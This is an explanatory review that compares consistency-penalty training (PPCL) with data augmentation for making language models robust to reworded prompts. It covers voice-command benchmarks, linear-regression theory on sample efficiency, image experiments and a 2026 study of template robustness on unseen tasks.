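PPCL did better in four of the six rows, tied in one and did worse in one. Qiang and colleagues count five wins, but both methods left a PDR of 3.69% on paraphrase intents. Two of the four wins, on oronym and synonym intents, were by less than 0.3 points, which is at most seven or eight of the 2,974 test commands. An accuracy of about 81% on that many commands has a standard error of 0.7 points from the choice of test commands alone. On intents, then, PPCL with a small set and augmentation with a large one performed equally well.

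On slots, PPCL's average recovery was ten points higher than the large augmentation's, but that lead depends on synonyms, where PPCL recovered 85% and the large augmentation 53%. On oronyms and paraphrases alone, PPCL averaged 61% and the large augmentation 63%. Synonyms also caused the smallest of the three slot drops, so each point of F1 regained there adds more to the recovery percentage. Assuming again that clean scores were unchanged, PPCL led by about 3.4 points of F1 on oronyms and 2.5 on synonyms and trailed by 1.7 on paraphrases, for an average lead of 1.4 points.

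Augmentation did slightly worse with 50,000 oronym copies than with 3,000, on both intents and slots. So plain augmentation also matched the large set's results with 17 times fewer copies. The extra oronyms may have been too similar to teach the model anything new, or the difference may be noise. Because adding copies didn't help, PPCL's 11-point lead on oronym slots doesn't show how many copies the penalty replaces.

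Extra copies helped most with paraphrases. Increasing them from 6,000 to 50,000 raised augmentation's recovery from 31% to 57% on intents and from 45% to 74% on slots. A paraphrase can change a sentence in many more ways than a word swap can, so a larger set plausibly gives the model more new variations. PPCL made up the whole difference on intents but only about half of it on slots. Its paraphrase penalty compares average outputs and ignores the order of the labels, which could explain why it fell short on slots, where order matters.

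The synonym results are the best evidence for the claim. More copies helped there, but PPCL still did better with a tenth as many, by a narrow margin on intents and a clear one on slots.

### ATIS and SNIPS

Qiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two smaller tests, but without a large augmentation run. These results can show whether the penalty helps at a given number of copies, but not how many copies it saves.

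| Perturbation and task | ATIS, augmentation | ATIS, PPCL | SNIPS, augmentation | SNIPS, PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oronyms, intent | 91% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Oronyms, slots | 101% | 104% | 86% | 92% |
| Synonyms, intent | 49% | 69% | 64% | 106% |
| Synonyms, slots | 59% | 94% | 67% | 89% |
| Paraphrases, intent | 17% | 39% | 34% | 44% |
| Paraphrases, slots | 36% | 77% | 29% | 30% |

Two of these recoveries differ from the published ones because the published ones don't match the drop rates printed beside them. For augmentation on ATIS oronym intents, the published figure is 83% but the drop rates give 91%, and for PPCL on SNIPS synonym intents, the published figure is 118% but the drop rates give 106%. A recovery above 100% means the model scored higher on the perturbed commands than on the clean ones.

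PPCL is ahead in all twelve rows, as it was in all six on MASSIVE. Some of these leads are too small to mean much. For example, the original drop on SNIPS oronym intents was 1.42%, or at most ten commands out of 700, so the difference between recovering 84% and 100% of it is one or two commands. The leads on ATIS paraphrases and on synonym slots in both datasets are too large to dismiss in this way.

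The ATIS results also show that ignoring the order of labels can't fully explain the results for paraphrase slots. On ATIS, the penalty on average outputs raised recovery from 36% to 77%, the largest gain on slots in the study, while the same penalty added one point on SNIPS.

Some of the slot labels on the SNIPS paraphrases may be wrong. Without any defence, LLaMA-7b lost 41% of its slot score on the paraphrases, JointBERT 39%, GPT-2 46%, and GPT-3.5, given ten examples in its prompt, 33%. Such large losses across very different models suggest a possible fault in the labels, which a program assigned to the paraphrases. If many of them are wrong, no training method could recover the loss.

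### How fair was the comparison?

Qiang and colleagues tuned the PPCL weights for each dataset. Plain augmentation is one setting of those weights, so a search that includes nearby values should rarely do worse than augmentation on the data used to choose them. This makes eighteen wins out of eighteen less impressive. If the advantage came from the search, only part of it would carry over to new commands. They don't state whether they chose the weights on the development commands, which each dataset sets aside for tuning, or on the test commands. The search alone could easily produce a gain of two or three points, but it is unlikely to produce one of 38.

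The paper also doesn't give the number of epochs for the augmentation runs, so they may have trained for less time than PPCL, which had two extra epochs after the first five. If so, part of the gap between PPCL and small-set augmentation would be due to training time. But two more epochs can't account for much of the recovery by themselves, since the JS-only model also trained further and barely improved.

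Qiang and colleagues also did not report repeat runs or error bars. Fine-tuning the same model twice with a different random order of examples usually gives slightly different scores, so without repeats we can't tell how much of each difference comes from this randomness. The differences go in the same direction across three datasets, which is more reassuring on this point than any single row of results.

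The largest limitation is that the same procedures generated both the training copies and the test commands. A model trained on WordNet synonyms was also tested on WordNet synonyms, with the same three-word limit and the same filter, so it may have learned the generator's patterns rather than a general tolerance for unusual wording. Qiang and colleagues did not test, for example, whether a model trained on synonyms could handle paraphrases. This limitation applies equally to augmentation and PPCL, so it doesn't favour either, but the recoveries are probably higher than they would be in a deployed assistant.

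Oronyms are only a stand-in for speech recognition errors. Rodrigues and Vas came closer to real errors by having a synthetic voice read 120 commands, adding noise, and transcribing the result with Whisper, a speech recognition model. At the highest noise level, where Whisper got 28.9% of the words wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5's intent accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, and that of a simple classifier based on word counts fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. Claude had no training on noisy transcripts. Its PDR of about 6% was well below LLaMA-7b's 16.67% on oronyms, although the comparison is loose because the datasets differ. MASSIVE could also have been tested on real mishearings, because its English commands come from SLURP, which includes recordings and automatic transcripts.

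### What the penalty costs to compute

Using ten times fewer copies cuts computation by less than a factor of ten, because the model still has to process the clean commands. In PPCL, it had already processed them five times before the penalty was introduced. Counting forward passes gives a fairer comparison. In each pass, the model reads one prompt with its response and computes the output probabilities.

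The totals assume that every run starts with the same five epochs on the 11,514 clean commands (57,570 forward passes), then goes twice through all the clean commands and all of the run's perturbed copies. The paper does not confirm this for the augmentation runs, so the totals are estimates.

| Method | Perturbed copies | Passes in the last two epochs | Passes in all seven epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
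| Augmentation, small set | 3,000–6,000 | 29,000–35,000 | 87,000–93,000 |
| PPCL, small set | 3,000–6,000 | 29,000–35,000 | 87,000–93,000 |
| Augmentation, large set | 50,000 | 123,000 | 181,000 |

On these assumptions, PPCL needs about a quarter as many passes as the large augmentation in the last two epochs, and about half as many over the whole of training. The difference would be greater if the augmentation runs trained on the large set from the beginning, because five epochs on 61,514 commands would take about 308,000 passes, more than three times PPCL's total.

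PPCL and small-set augmentation need the same number of passes, so the only extra computation the penalty requires is the JS divergence. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how long training steps take with a similar penalty in *R-Drop*. They put each training example through a model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and penalised the KL divergence between the two outputs. Each step took longer than in ordinary training, but about as long as a step with twice the batch size and no penalty, so calculating the divergence added almost no time.

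Liang and colleagues also found that the model needed more training to converge with the penalty but ended up better. Applying the penalty only every second, fifth or tenth step made training faster, but the model soon began to overfit, learning its training examples so closely that it did worse on new ones. Their task was translation and each pair was the same input repeated, so a penalty on perturbed commands may behave differently.

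Choosing the weights can take more computation than the small set saves. If a developer tries five combinations and trains each for two epochs, the trials take 145,000 to 175,000 passes, compared with 123,000 for a single run with the large set. Augmentation also needs some tuning, but it has no penalty weight to set. The small set is a clearer advantage when the copies are expensive to make, for instance if people have to write the paraphrases or check their labels. Qiang and colleagues generated theirs automatically, and for a developer who can do the same, making another 45,000 copies mostly takes computing time.

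## Why might a penalty need fewer augmented examples?

The voice-assistant results suggest that a penalty can replace some perturbed copies, but they don't explain how. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, where they prove that, in a simple model, a strict consistency penalty never leaves more error than augmentation with the same copies, and usually leaves less. Their penalty method trains on the answers to the original examples only and uses the copies only for the consistency penalty. That makes it closer to the "JS only" variant in Qiang and colleagues' tests than to PPCL, which also trains on the answers to the perturbed prompts.

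### Fewer weights to learn

The simple model is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features. Training estimates the weights from examples whose labels contain random errors.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Features, each with one weight to learn | 30 |
| N | Labelled original examples | 50 |
| σ² | Variance of the random errors in the labels | 1 |
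| α | Perturbed copies of each original | 1 |
| d_aug | Independent directions in which copies differ from their originals | 20 |
| d′ | The part of d_aug in which augmentation still fits random errors | 0 to 20 |

Yang and colleagues measure excess error on originals and copies together. Excess error is the mean squared gap between the model's predictions and those of the true weights. It is a textbook result that ordinary regression has an expected excess error of σ²/N for each weight it learns. With 30 weights, 50 examples and σ² = 1, this is 30/50 = 0.6.

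A strict constraint requires the model to give the same prediction for an original and its copy. If the copy differs only in one feature, the model can satisfy the constraint only by giving that feature a weight of zero. Perturbations that vary 20 independent directions therefore remove 20 dimensions from the problem, and the expected excess error falls to

(d − d_aug)·σ²/N = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2

Augmentation adds the copies to the training set with the original labels. Its expected excess error is

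(d − d_aug + d′)·σ²/N

which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on d′. At the upper end, augmentation would need 150 labelled originals to match what the constraint achieves with 50.

The difference arises because an augmented copy repeats its original's label, including the random error in that label. The copies therefore add no new information about the answers. They only show which features don't matter, and augmentation may not use all of that evidence.

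### What d′ measures, and when the methods tie

In a small sample, a feature that has no bearing on the answer will still correlate slightly with the label errors, so ordinary regression gives it some weight. If each augmented copy doubles the feature and keeps the label, a regression on that feature alone gives it 60% of the weight it would have without augmentation. The feature then adds 0.9 to d′, so augmentation removes only a tenth of the error the feature causes.

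Suppose instead that each copy flips the feature's sign. Any weight that improves the fit on the originals worsens it equally on the copies, so the best weight is zero and the feature adds nothing to d′. In the 30-feature example, flipping all 20 perturbed features gives augmentation an error of 0.2, the same as the constraint's. Doubling them instead gives a d′ of about 17 and an error of about 0.54. Yang and colleagues simulated various mixtures of doubled and flipped features, and the errors matched their formula.

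The formal definition covers any perturbation:

d′ = tr(Mᵀ(P_A − P_S)M) ÷ (1 + α)

M is the matrix that repeats each label for the original and its copies. P_A projects a set of labels onto the predictions that an unconstrained linear model can make, and P_S projects it onto those that also satisfy the constraint. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula measures how much the unconstrained model's extra freedom helps it fit the repeated label errors. If that freedom doesn't help, d′ is zero and the methods tie. They also tie if the labels contain no random errors, since both formulas are multiples of σ².

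The sign flip produces a tie because an original and its mirror image form a complete set. Flipping again only returns the original. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, prove a related result for networks with several layers but no non-linear steps. If augmentation applies every transformation in a complete set and the penalty is very strong, both methods have the same best solution. The penalty also creates additional saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum, so the two methods may not reach that solution equally quickly. Nobody can list every rewording of a prompt, so text augmentation always uses an incomplete set, and these results don't rule out that a penalty helps in that case.

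The theorem also suggests how a penalty could reduce the number of augmented copies needed, although its N counts only labelled originals. The strict constraint depends on the copies only through the directions in which they differ from their originals. In the example, 20 copies that differ in 20 independent directions would be enough, and another thousand copies in the same directions would not change the constraint.

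### The penalty already inside augmentation

Augmentation also discourages inconsistency, even though its loss contains no explicit term for it. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, studied models that apply a weighted sum to fixed features of the input. They showed that the average loss over an example's copies is approximately

loss at the average features + ½·l″·(variance of the output across copies)

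where l″ is the curvature of the loss. The variance term is a consistency penalty, because it is zero when the model gives the same output for every copy. For common losses such as squared error, it doesn't depend on the label.

The approximation is exact for squared error, which gives another way to read Yang and colleagues' theorem. Augmentation penalises the variance across copies with a fixed weight of 1, while the strict constraint amounts to an infinite weight. Adding an explicit penalty lets a developer choose the weight.

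Dao and colleagues tested their approximation on images of digits and objects perturbed by rotations, crops and blurs. On the digits, including the variance term brought the predictions closer to those of a model trained on the real augmented data. With LeNet, a small neural network, training on averaged features alone gave nearly the same result as no augmentation. Dao and colleagues suggest that the variance term may be the dominant effect in networks that learn their own features, but note that their theory isn't exact for such networks.

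For the cross-entropy loss, a similar split is exact and holds for any network that outputs probabilities, including a language model. If c and p are the outputs on the clean and perturbed prompts, the definitions give

L_C + L_P = 2·(cross-entropy of the blended output) + 2·B(c, p)

The blended output gives each answer a probability proportional to √(c_i·p_i). B(c, p) is the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ √(c_i·p_i), which is zero when c and p are identical and grows without limit as their overlap approaches zero.

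For the outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) in the earlier voice-command example, L_C + L_P is 1.139, of which 0.905 comes from the blended output and 0.235 from disagreement. The JS term with a weight of 1 adds 0.107, which increases the loss from disagreement by a little under half. When the two outputs are close together, the increase is almost exactly half. If there are two labels and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 on the clean prompt and 0.01 on the perturbed one, the increase is only a fifth.

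However, the implicit penalty does not capture shifts in probability from one wrong answer to another, while an explicit JS term does. Such a shift changes the disagreement part, but the blended part changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total stays the same.

PPCL at ordinary weights is therefore much closer to augmentation than to the strict constraint in the theorem. This may also be why the exact weight mattered little in Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests.

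### When the perturbation changes the correct answer

A strict constraint is harmful if the answer should change, because it removes information that the model needs. Yang and colleagues therefore analysed a penalty with a finite weight, λ. With the best choice of λ, the expected excess error on the original examples is at most

σ²(d − d_aug)/N + b·√(σ²T/N)

Here b is the typical change in the correct answer between an original and its copy, and T compares the spread of the original data with the size of the perturbations. Augmentation's expected excess error is at least

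σ²d/(N·c_X·c_S) + b̃²

where c_X and c_S measure how much the perturbations distort the data and b̃ is a reweighted version of b.

As N grows, the limit on the penalty's error falls to zero, but b̃² remains for augmentation because it trains on wrong labels for the altered copies, and more examples of the same kind don't correct them. The penalty-trained model learns its answers only from the originals, so its remaining error comes from the penalty forcing too much agreement between originals and copies. The developer can reduce that error by lowering λ, and the best λ in the proof shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

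In a simulation, Yang and colleagues again used 30 features and 50 examples, but only the first ten features affected the answer. They added random noise to the last 24 features, including four that affected the answer. A penalty with a weight of 3.2 gave the lowest error and beat augmentation. The best weight depends on how much the perturbations alter the answers. Developers rarely know this and would have to estimate it by tuning.

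PPCL doesn't have this protection. If a paraphrase changes the correct answer, L_P trains the model on the wrong label, just as augmentation does, and the JS term also pushes the model towards that label.

### How many copies does the penalty replace?

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to a network with two layers. The first layer computes weighted sums and sets negative results to zero, and the second adds up the results with further weights. The constraint makes the first layer's outputs identical for an original and its copies. Leaving out factors that both methods share, the limits on the excess error are:

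- **Constraint:** √((d − d_aug)/N)
- **Augmentation:** the larger of √(d/((α + 1)·N)) and √((d − d_aug)/N)

Adding copies reduces only the first expression for augmentation. The two limits become equal once α + 1 reaches d/(d − d_aug). With 30 features, they become equal at two copies per example if the perturbations vary 20 directions, nine copies if they vary 27, and 29 copies if they vary 29. The penalty therefore saves the most examples when the perturbations vary nearly all the irrelevant directions and the developer has few copies of each example.

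This result is the paper's closest to PPCL's claim about copies, but it is weaker than the linear theorem. It compares upper limits on error, and a higher limit doesn't prove a higher error. Yang and colleagues prove the limit for the constraint but support the limit for augmentation with a short argument that counts each copy as if it were a separate example. The proof for the constraint also assumes that perturbations vary continuously, but typing errors and synonyms don't.

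Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, give a newer account of why augmentation benefits from more copies. They limit the gap between a model's error on its augmented training set and its error on new data by the sum of three terms:

- how far augmentation shifts the data away from the original distribution
- how much the trained model depends on the particular originals
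- how much it depends on the particular perturbations that the developer happened to sample

The last term tends to shrink as the developer samples more perturbations, and it vanishes if every example receives the complete set. Bouyahia and colleagues don't analyse a consistency penalty, but in Yang and colleagues' linear model, a strict constraint gives the same weights for any sample of copies that covers the same directions. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a penalty reduces the last term without the extra copies, at least when the sample already covers the relevant directions.

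The bound also describes a trade-off in the strength of the perturbations. Stronger perturbations do more to stop the model from memorising its training examples, but they also make the training data less like the inputs the model will receive in use.

The voice-assistant results loosely fit this explanation. On MASSIVE, the penalty added the least benefit on oronyms, the only kind of perturbation where extra copies didn't improve augmentation. With only six comparisons, this is only weak evidence for the theory.

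### The test on images

Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained a neural network on 10,000 labelled images and made copies with random changes such as rotation, colour shifts and shearing. The penalty was the distance between the network's predictions for an original and its copy. As in the theory, it did not use the copies' labels. Each figure is the average accuracy on unaltered test images over five runs, with a penalty weight of 10.

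| Copies per image | Changes applied to each copy | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67.92% | 70.06% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.04% | 70.77% |
| 7 | 2 | 69.25% | 70.74% |
| 15 | 2 | 69.30% | 70.31% |
| 7 | 1 | 68.56% | 70.66% |
| 7 | 5 | 69.97% | 70.01% |
| 7 | 10 | 69.66% | 68.95% |

With the penalty, one augmented copy per image gave 70.06% accuracy, compared with 69.30% for fifteen copies without it. The saving looks large partly because augmentation alone had almost stopped improving accuracy after three copies. The 0.76-point lead is small but probably real, because Yang and colleagues report the setting with seven copies and two changes three times, and the penalty's accuracy varied only from 70.52% to 70.74%.

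The result depended on the penalty's weight. In a separate comparison, augmentation scored 69.40%, while the penalty scored 68.63% with a weight of 1, 70.56% with a weight of 5 and 68.65% with a weight of 20. The paper describes no separate set of images for choosing the weight, so the best figures may slightly overstate the penalty's performance.

When each copy was changed ten times in succession, the penalty did 0.7 points worse than augmentation. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of these images no longer showed their original category, so the penalty enforced agreement between images that should have been classified differently. This seems to conflict with their theorem, in which changes that alter the correct answer harm the penalty less than they harm augmentation. But the theorem assumes the best weight for each kind of perturbation, and they kept the weight at 10. A lower weight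 might have reversed the result, but they don't report results for one.

These tests date from 2022 and used a small image classifier, but they are still informative because both methods used the same network, training schedule and number of copies. Qiang and colleagues' paper doesn't establish that its own comparison held these constant.

### Why did the penalty need labels on voice commands?

A penalty that didn't use labels for the copies beat augmentation on the images, but the same kind of penalty did far worse than augmentation on voice commands.

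There is a theoretical reason to expect a penalty to work. Wang and colleagues prove that a model's error under the worst perturbation is at most the sum of its training error on clean examples, the distance between its outputs on clean and perturbed examples, and a term that depends on the size of the model and the number of examples. If the perturbations preserve the answer, a model that is accurate on clean prompts and consistent across wordings must also be accurate on perturbed prompts. The guarantee is useful only if training makes the outputs agree, which it apparently did not do on the voice commands.

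The length of training is a plausible reason. Yang and colleagues trained their image network for about 210 passes through the original images and applied the penalty throughout, so the network had less opportunity to learn inconsistent predictions. Qiang and colleagues introduced their penalty only for the last two epochs, when the model may already have been confident in its wrong readings of garbled commands. The JS penalty corrects such mistakes only weakly.

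The share of examples with copies also differed. Every image in the main comparison had seven copies, but at most about half of the MASSIVE commands had any. The command model therefore had fewer chances to learn which differences to ignore.

The two experiments also measured different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. The image experiment tested the network on unaltered photographs and showed that consistency training helped it recognise new clean images. Qiang and colleagues measured how much performance the model lost on perturbed commands. A penalty could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

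Neither paper tests these explanations, so they are inferences. A run that applied the JS penalty from the first epoch, for many more epochs and without perturbed labels, would help to distinguish between them.

### What carries over to language models

The exact split of the cross-entropy loss applies to language models, but the error formulas don't. The linear theorem assumes enough varied examples to determine every weight, whereas LLaMA-7b has far more parameters than it had training commands. There is also no agreed way to count d or d_aug for such a model, so the formulas can't predict how many fewer paraphrases a penalty would need.

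In a linear model, a direction also means the same thing in every example, so once the constraint sets a feature's weight to zero, that feature no longer affects any prediction. A language model may learn that "rouse" and "wake" are interchangeable in a request for an alarm without learning anything about "novel" and "new", or even about "rouse" in another sentence. It may therefore learn much less from each rewording than the linear model in the theorem learns from each perturbed feature. Dong (2023), in *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees*, describes consistency training more generally as reducing the dimension of the space of functions a model can learn. That description could apply to a language model, but it doesn't give the size of the reduction.

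The strict constraint also requires exact invariance, but synonyms and paraphrases preserve meaning only approximately. Oronyms are a further problem because they change the literal meaning, and Qiang and colleagues still expect the model to recover the user's intention. Someone could be called "Mi Moore", and a model that always ignored the difference in wording would never find her email address.

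The benefit also depends on random errors in the labels, because the excess error in the linear theorem is proportional to σ². A penalty therefore has more error to correct on a dataset with ambiguous categories than on one with clear answers. The benefit could be smaller on tasks such as arithmetic, where the labels are usually reliable, although a language model can also overfit in ways unrelated to label errors.

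Finally, the main theorem applies to error on the same originals and copies that the model trained on. Yang and colleagues also analyse a shift between training and test data. There, the constrained model's error stays low because the constraint has removed the features that shift, while augmentation can leave some weight on them. But they assume that the training perturbations cover every direction that will shift. Training only on synonyms would not cover typing errors or new instruction templates.

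Duan and Montúfar cite earlier experiments in which invariance learned through augmentation deteriorated quickly as the data drifted, while invariance learned with a penalty held up better. Sadrieh and Štefánik's results for language models on unseen tasks are less favourable to the penalty.

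## Does the advantage hold for unfamiliar prompts and tasks?

The advantage mostly doesn't hold. In September 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik compared PPCL with simpler ways of training on several templates, and tested the models on kinds of task absent from the training data. PPCL did about as well as plain augmentation on three of the four models and clearly worse on the fourth.

### New tasks and new templates

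Sadrieh and Štefánik fine-tuned Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. They used the base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so that any difference in robustness would come from the methods. For the two larger models, they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

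The training data came from 48 datasets, mostly question answering, sentiment classification and summarisation. The 11 test datasets covered other tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or what a pronoun refers to. Each dataset had several templates, with an average of about six in the training data. In one test task, the model has to choose whether a couple whispering in the row behind or a tall person sitting in front is the more likely reason for "My view of the movie screen was blocked". The templates for this task include a request for the best option, an exercise, and a request for help from someone hesitating between the two.

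These templates reword and rearrange the whole prompt, whereas Qiang and colleagues replaced at most three words with synonyms. The test is also harder because both the task and its templates are new to the model.

### Four ways to fill a batch

Training on several templates is a form of data augmentation, since the example stays the same while the wording around it changes. Sadrieh and Štefánik varied which of these prompts shared a batch, and therefore an update:

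- Single template: each dataset appears in only one template. This is ordinary fine-tuning and serves as the baseline.
- All shuffled: every example appears in every template, in random order.
- All in one batch: all the templates of an example go into the same batch.
- One at a time: each batch uses only one template.

They then trained the same models with two methods that add a term to the loss. The first was PPCL, with all three weights set to 1 and the JS divergence computed between average outputs, as Qiang and colleagues did for paraphrases. The second was contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN), which pulls together the model's internal states for two wordings of the same example and pushes apart the states for prompts that look alike but mean different things. Without the push, a model could minimise the added term by giving every prompt the same internal state.

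PPCL and CoIN both need templates that share a target answer, and CoIN needs at least three of them. By the paper's template counts, ten of the 48 training datasets have too few and are excluded. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore added a control that shuffles only the shared-answer templates. It uses the same templates as PPCL but without the penalty, so it is the closest equivalent to Qiang and colleagues' comparison.

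### The scores on unseen tasks

Each cell gives the average score over all templates, then the score on the worst template. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Single template, five epochs | 0.519 / 0.354 | – | 0.494 / 0.242 | – |
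| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| Shared-answer templates, shuffled | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
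| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Varied templates helped the small models most. Varying the templates, with one per batch, raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B. Training on more templates also means more updates, so Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the single-template versions of these two models for five epochs to roughly match the number of updates. The extra updates accounted for about a fifth of the gain on Llama3.2-1B and a third on Qwen3-0.6B.

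On Llama3.1-8B, training on varied templates lowered worst-case performance. The single-template model scored 0.519 on its worst template, and every other method except CoIN scored between 0.458 and 0.493. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that this model was already strong after ordinary fine-tuning, which left less room for improvement.

PPCL's penalty added little benefit over shuffling the same templates. On three of the models, the two methods' worst-template scores were within 0.005 of each other. PPCL's average score was 0.015 higher on Llama3.1-8B and about the same on Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-0.6B, PPCL scored 0.028 lower on average and 0.048 lower on the worst template. PPCL also never had the highest worst-template score of all the methods, although this is the score a robustness method should improve most.

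The evidence that CoIN helps is stronger on larger models. It had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, though it beat the shuffled templates by only 0.005, and it was the only method to improve the worst case on Llama3.1-8B. On Llama3.2-1B, it had the lowest average of any multi-template method.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also measured accuracy by checking whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the others. By this measure, PPCL clearly succeeded only on Llama3.1-8B, where its average accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for all shuffled and 54.5% for a single template. Its worst-template accuracy on that model, 48.7%, was also the highest. On the other three models, PPCL's average was slightly below the single-template baseline's. This measure doesn't require the model to write an answer, so it can miss failures that a user would notice.

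Another alternative to training is to put worked examples in the prompt. With four examples, the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660 and scored 0.469 on its worst template, about level with PPCL. The examples came from the test tasks, which gave this method an advantage. On the other three models, it did much worse than training.

No method came close to removing the sensitivity. Sadrieh and Štefánik report a remaining gap between the best and worst templates of 40–57% of performance. Dividing each method's average gap by its average score gives nearly the same range, with the single-template baseline highest and the all-in-one-batch method lowest. By this calculation, the methods that train on several templates leave a gap of 40–47%. Chance inflates these figures somewhat because three of the test datasets have only 56 to 104 questions. With so few questions, the scores of the best and worst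 of up to 15 templates would differ even if all the templates were equally good.

### Why the agreement did not carry over

A penalty can fail because training doesn't reduce it, or because reducing it doesn't help on new tasks. To find out which, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the JS divergence between templates after training, both on the unseen tasks and on new examples from the training datasets with the same templates as in training.

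| Model | Single, familiar tasks | All shuffled, familiar tasks | PPCL, familiar tasks | Single, unseen tasks | All shuffled, unseen tasks | PPCL, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.0466 | 0.0145 | 0.0112 | 0.0325 | 0.0375 | 0.0400 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.0450 | 0.0112 | 0.0095 | 0.0379 | 0.0301 | 0.0283 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0557 | 0.0144 | 0.0167 | 0.0856 | 0.0770 | 0.0913 |
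| Qwen3-8B | 0.0739 | 0.0278 | 0.0245 | 0.0814 | 0.0619 | 0.0616 |

On familiar tasks, training on varied templates cut the divergence by a factor of roughly two to five, even without a consistency penalty in the loss. This fits with how cross-entropy loss implicitly penalises disagreement. PPCL reduced the divergence by a further 12–23% on three models but increased it on Qwen3-0.6B.

On unseen tasks, even the large reductions from varied templates mostly disappeared, as did PPCL's small additional reduction. On the two small models, PPCL had the highest divergence of any method, including the single-template baseline. The models had apparently learned to treat certain templates as interchangeable in certain tasks, but not to be less sensitive to wording in general.

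Divergence is also a poor predictor of the scores. On Llama3.2-1B, shuffled templates increased the divergence on unseen tasks from 0.0325 to 0.0375 but raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.310. Some divergence may be unavoidable when a model gets more wordings right.

CoIN failed to transfer for a different reason. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar a model's internal states were for two wordings of the same example than for different examples. At the last token of the answer, where the CoIN loss applies, CoIN's gap was 0.74 to 0.79 on the unseen tasks, and no other method exceeded 0.063. At the last token of the prompt, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and some plain schedules did better on both Llama models. CoIN had taught the models to group prompts once the correct answer was attached, but in use the model has to begin its answer from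 the prompt alone.

### Do templates pull the model in different directions?

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend training on one template at a time or shuffling all of them, because gradients from different templates partly conflict when combined in one batch. They computed a separate gradient for each template during all-in-one-batch training of the Llama models. The average cosine similarity between these gradients was about 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At least two templates' gradients had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters of Llama3.2-1B and 64% of the trainable parameters of Llama3.1-8B. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18–20% of their size. The conflict was strongest in the first layers, which depend most on the exact wording.

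If a batch contains several templates, the update combines these directions. If it contains only one, the update follows that template's direction, although a later update may partly undo it.

The conflict is well documented, but the 57–64% figure is less severe than it sounds. A parameter counts as contested if the gradients from any two templates disagree, so the share grows with the number of templates. Five unrelated gradients would disagree on about 94% of parameters. Gradients also disagree between examples that share a template, and it's hard to tell how much the templates add without measuring that disagreement.

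The scores support the explanation only weakly. All in one batch had a higher worst-template score than one at a time on three of the four models, but their averages over all four were almost equal (0.441 and 0.442). Sadrieh and Štefánik say that all in one batch narrows the gap mainly by lowering the best-template score. On Llama3.2-1B, its best score was lower than that of one at a time (0.608 compared with 0.634), but its worst score was higher (0.379 compared with 0.363). One at a time was also less stable during training. On Llama3.1-8B, its score on familiar tasks swung by up to ten points between checkpoints, so the result depends partly on when training stops.

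Gradient conflict matters for PPCL because the JS term needs both versions of an example in the same batch, so developers can't use the penalty in its usual form with only one template per batch. But the conflict can't fully explain PPCL's results, since the "all in one batch" method mixes templates in the same way and did much better than PPCL on the worst templates of both small models.

### Was PPCL tuned well enough?

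A poorly chosen weight could explain why PPCL did worse here, since Qiang and colleagues tuned its weights for each dataset. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried four values of λ3, the weight on the JS term, on both small models and chose 1. These are the scores for Qwen3-0.6B on the unseen tasks.

| λ3 | Average | Best template | Worst template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.639 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.639 | 0.359 |
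| 10 | 0.495 | 0.631 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.353 | 0.452 | 0.110 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 slightly improved the score on the worst template and slightly lowered the average. At 100, performance collapsed, presumably because agreement then counted for far more than correct answers. No weight brought the worst-template score near the 0.449 that Qwen3-0.6B reached with one template at a time. The sweep used shorter runs, though, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

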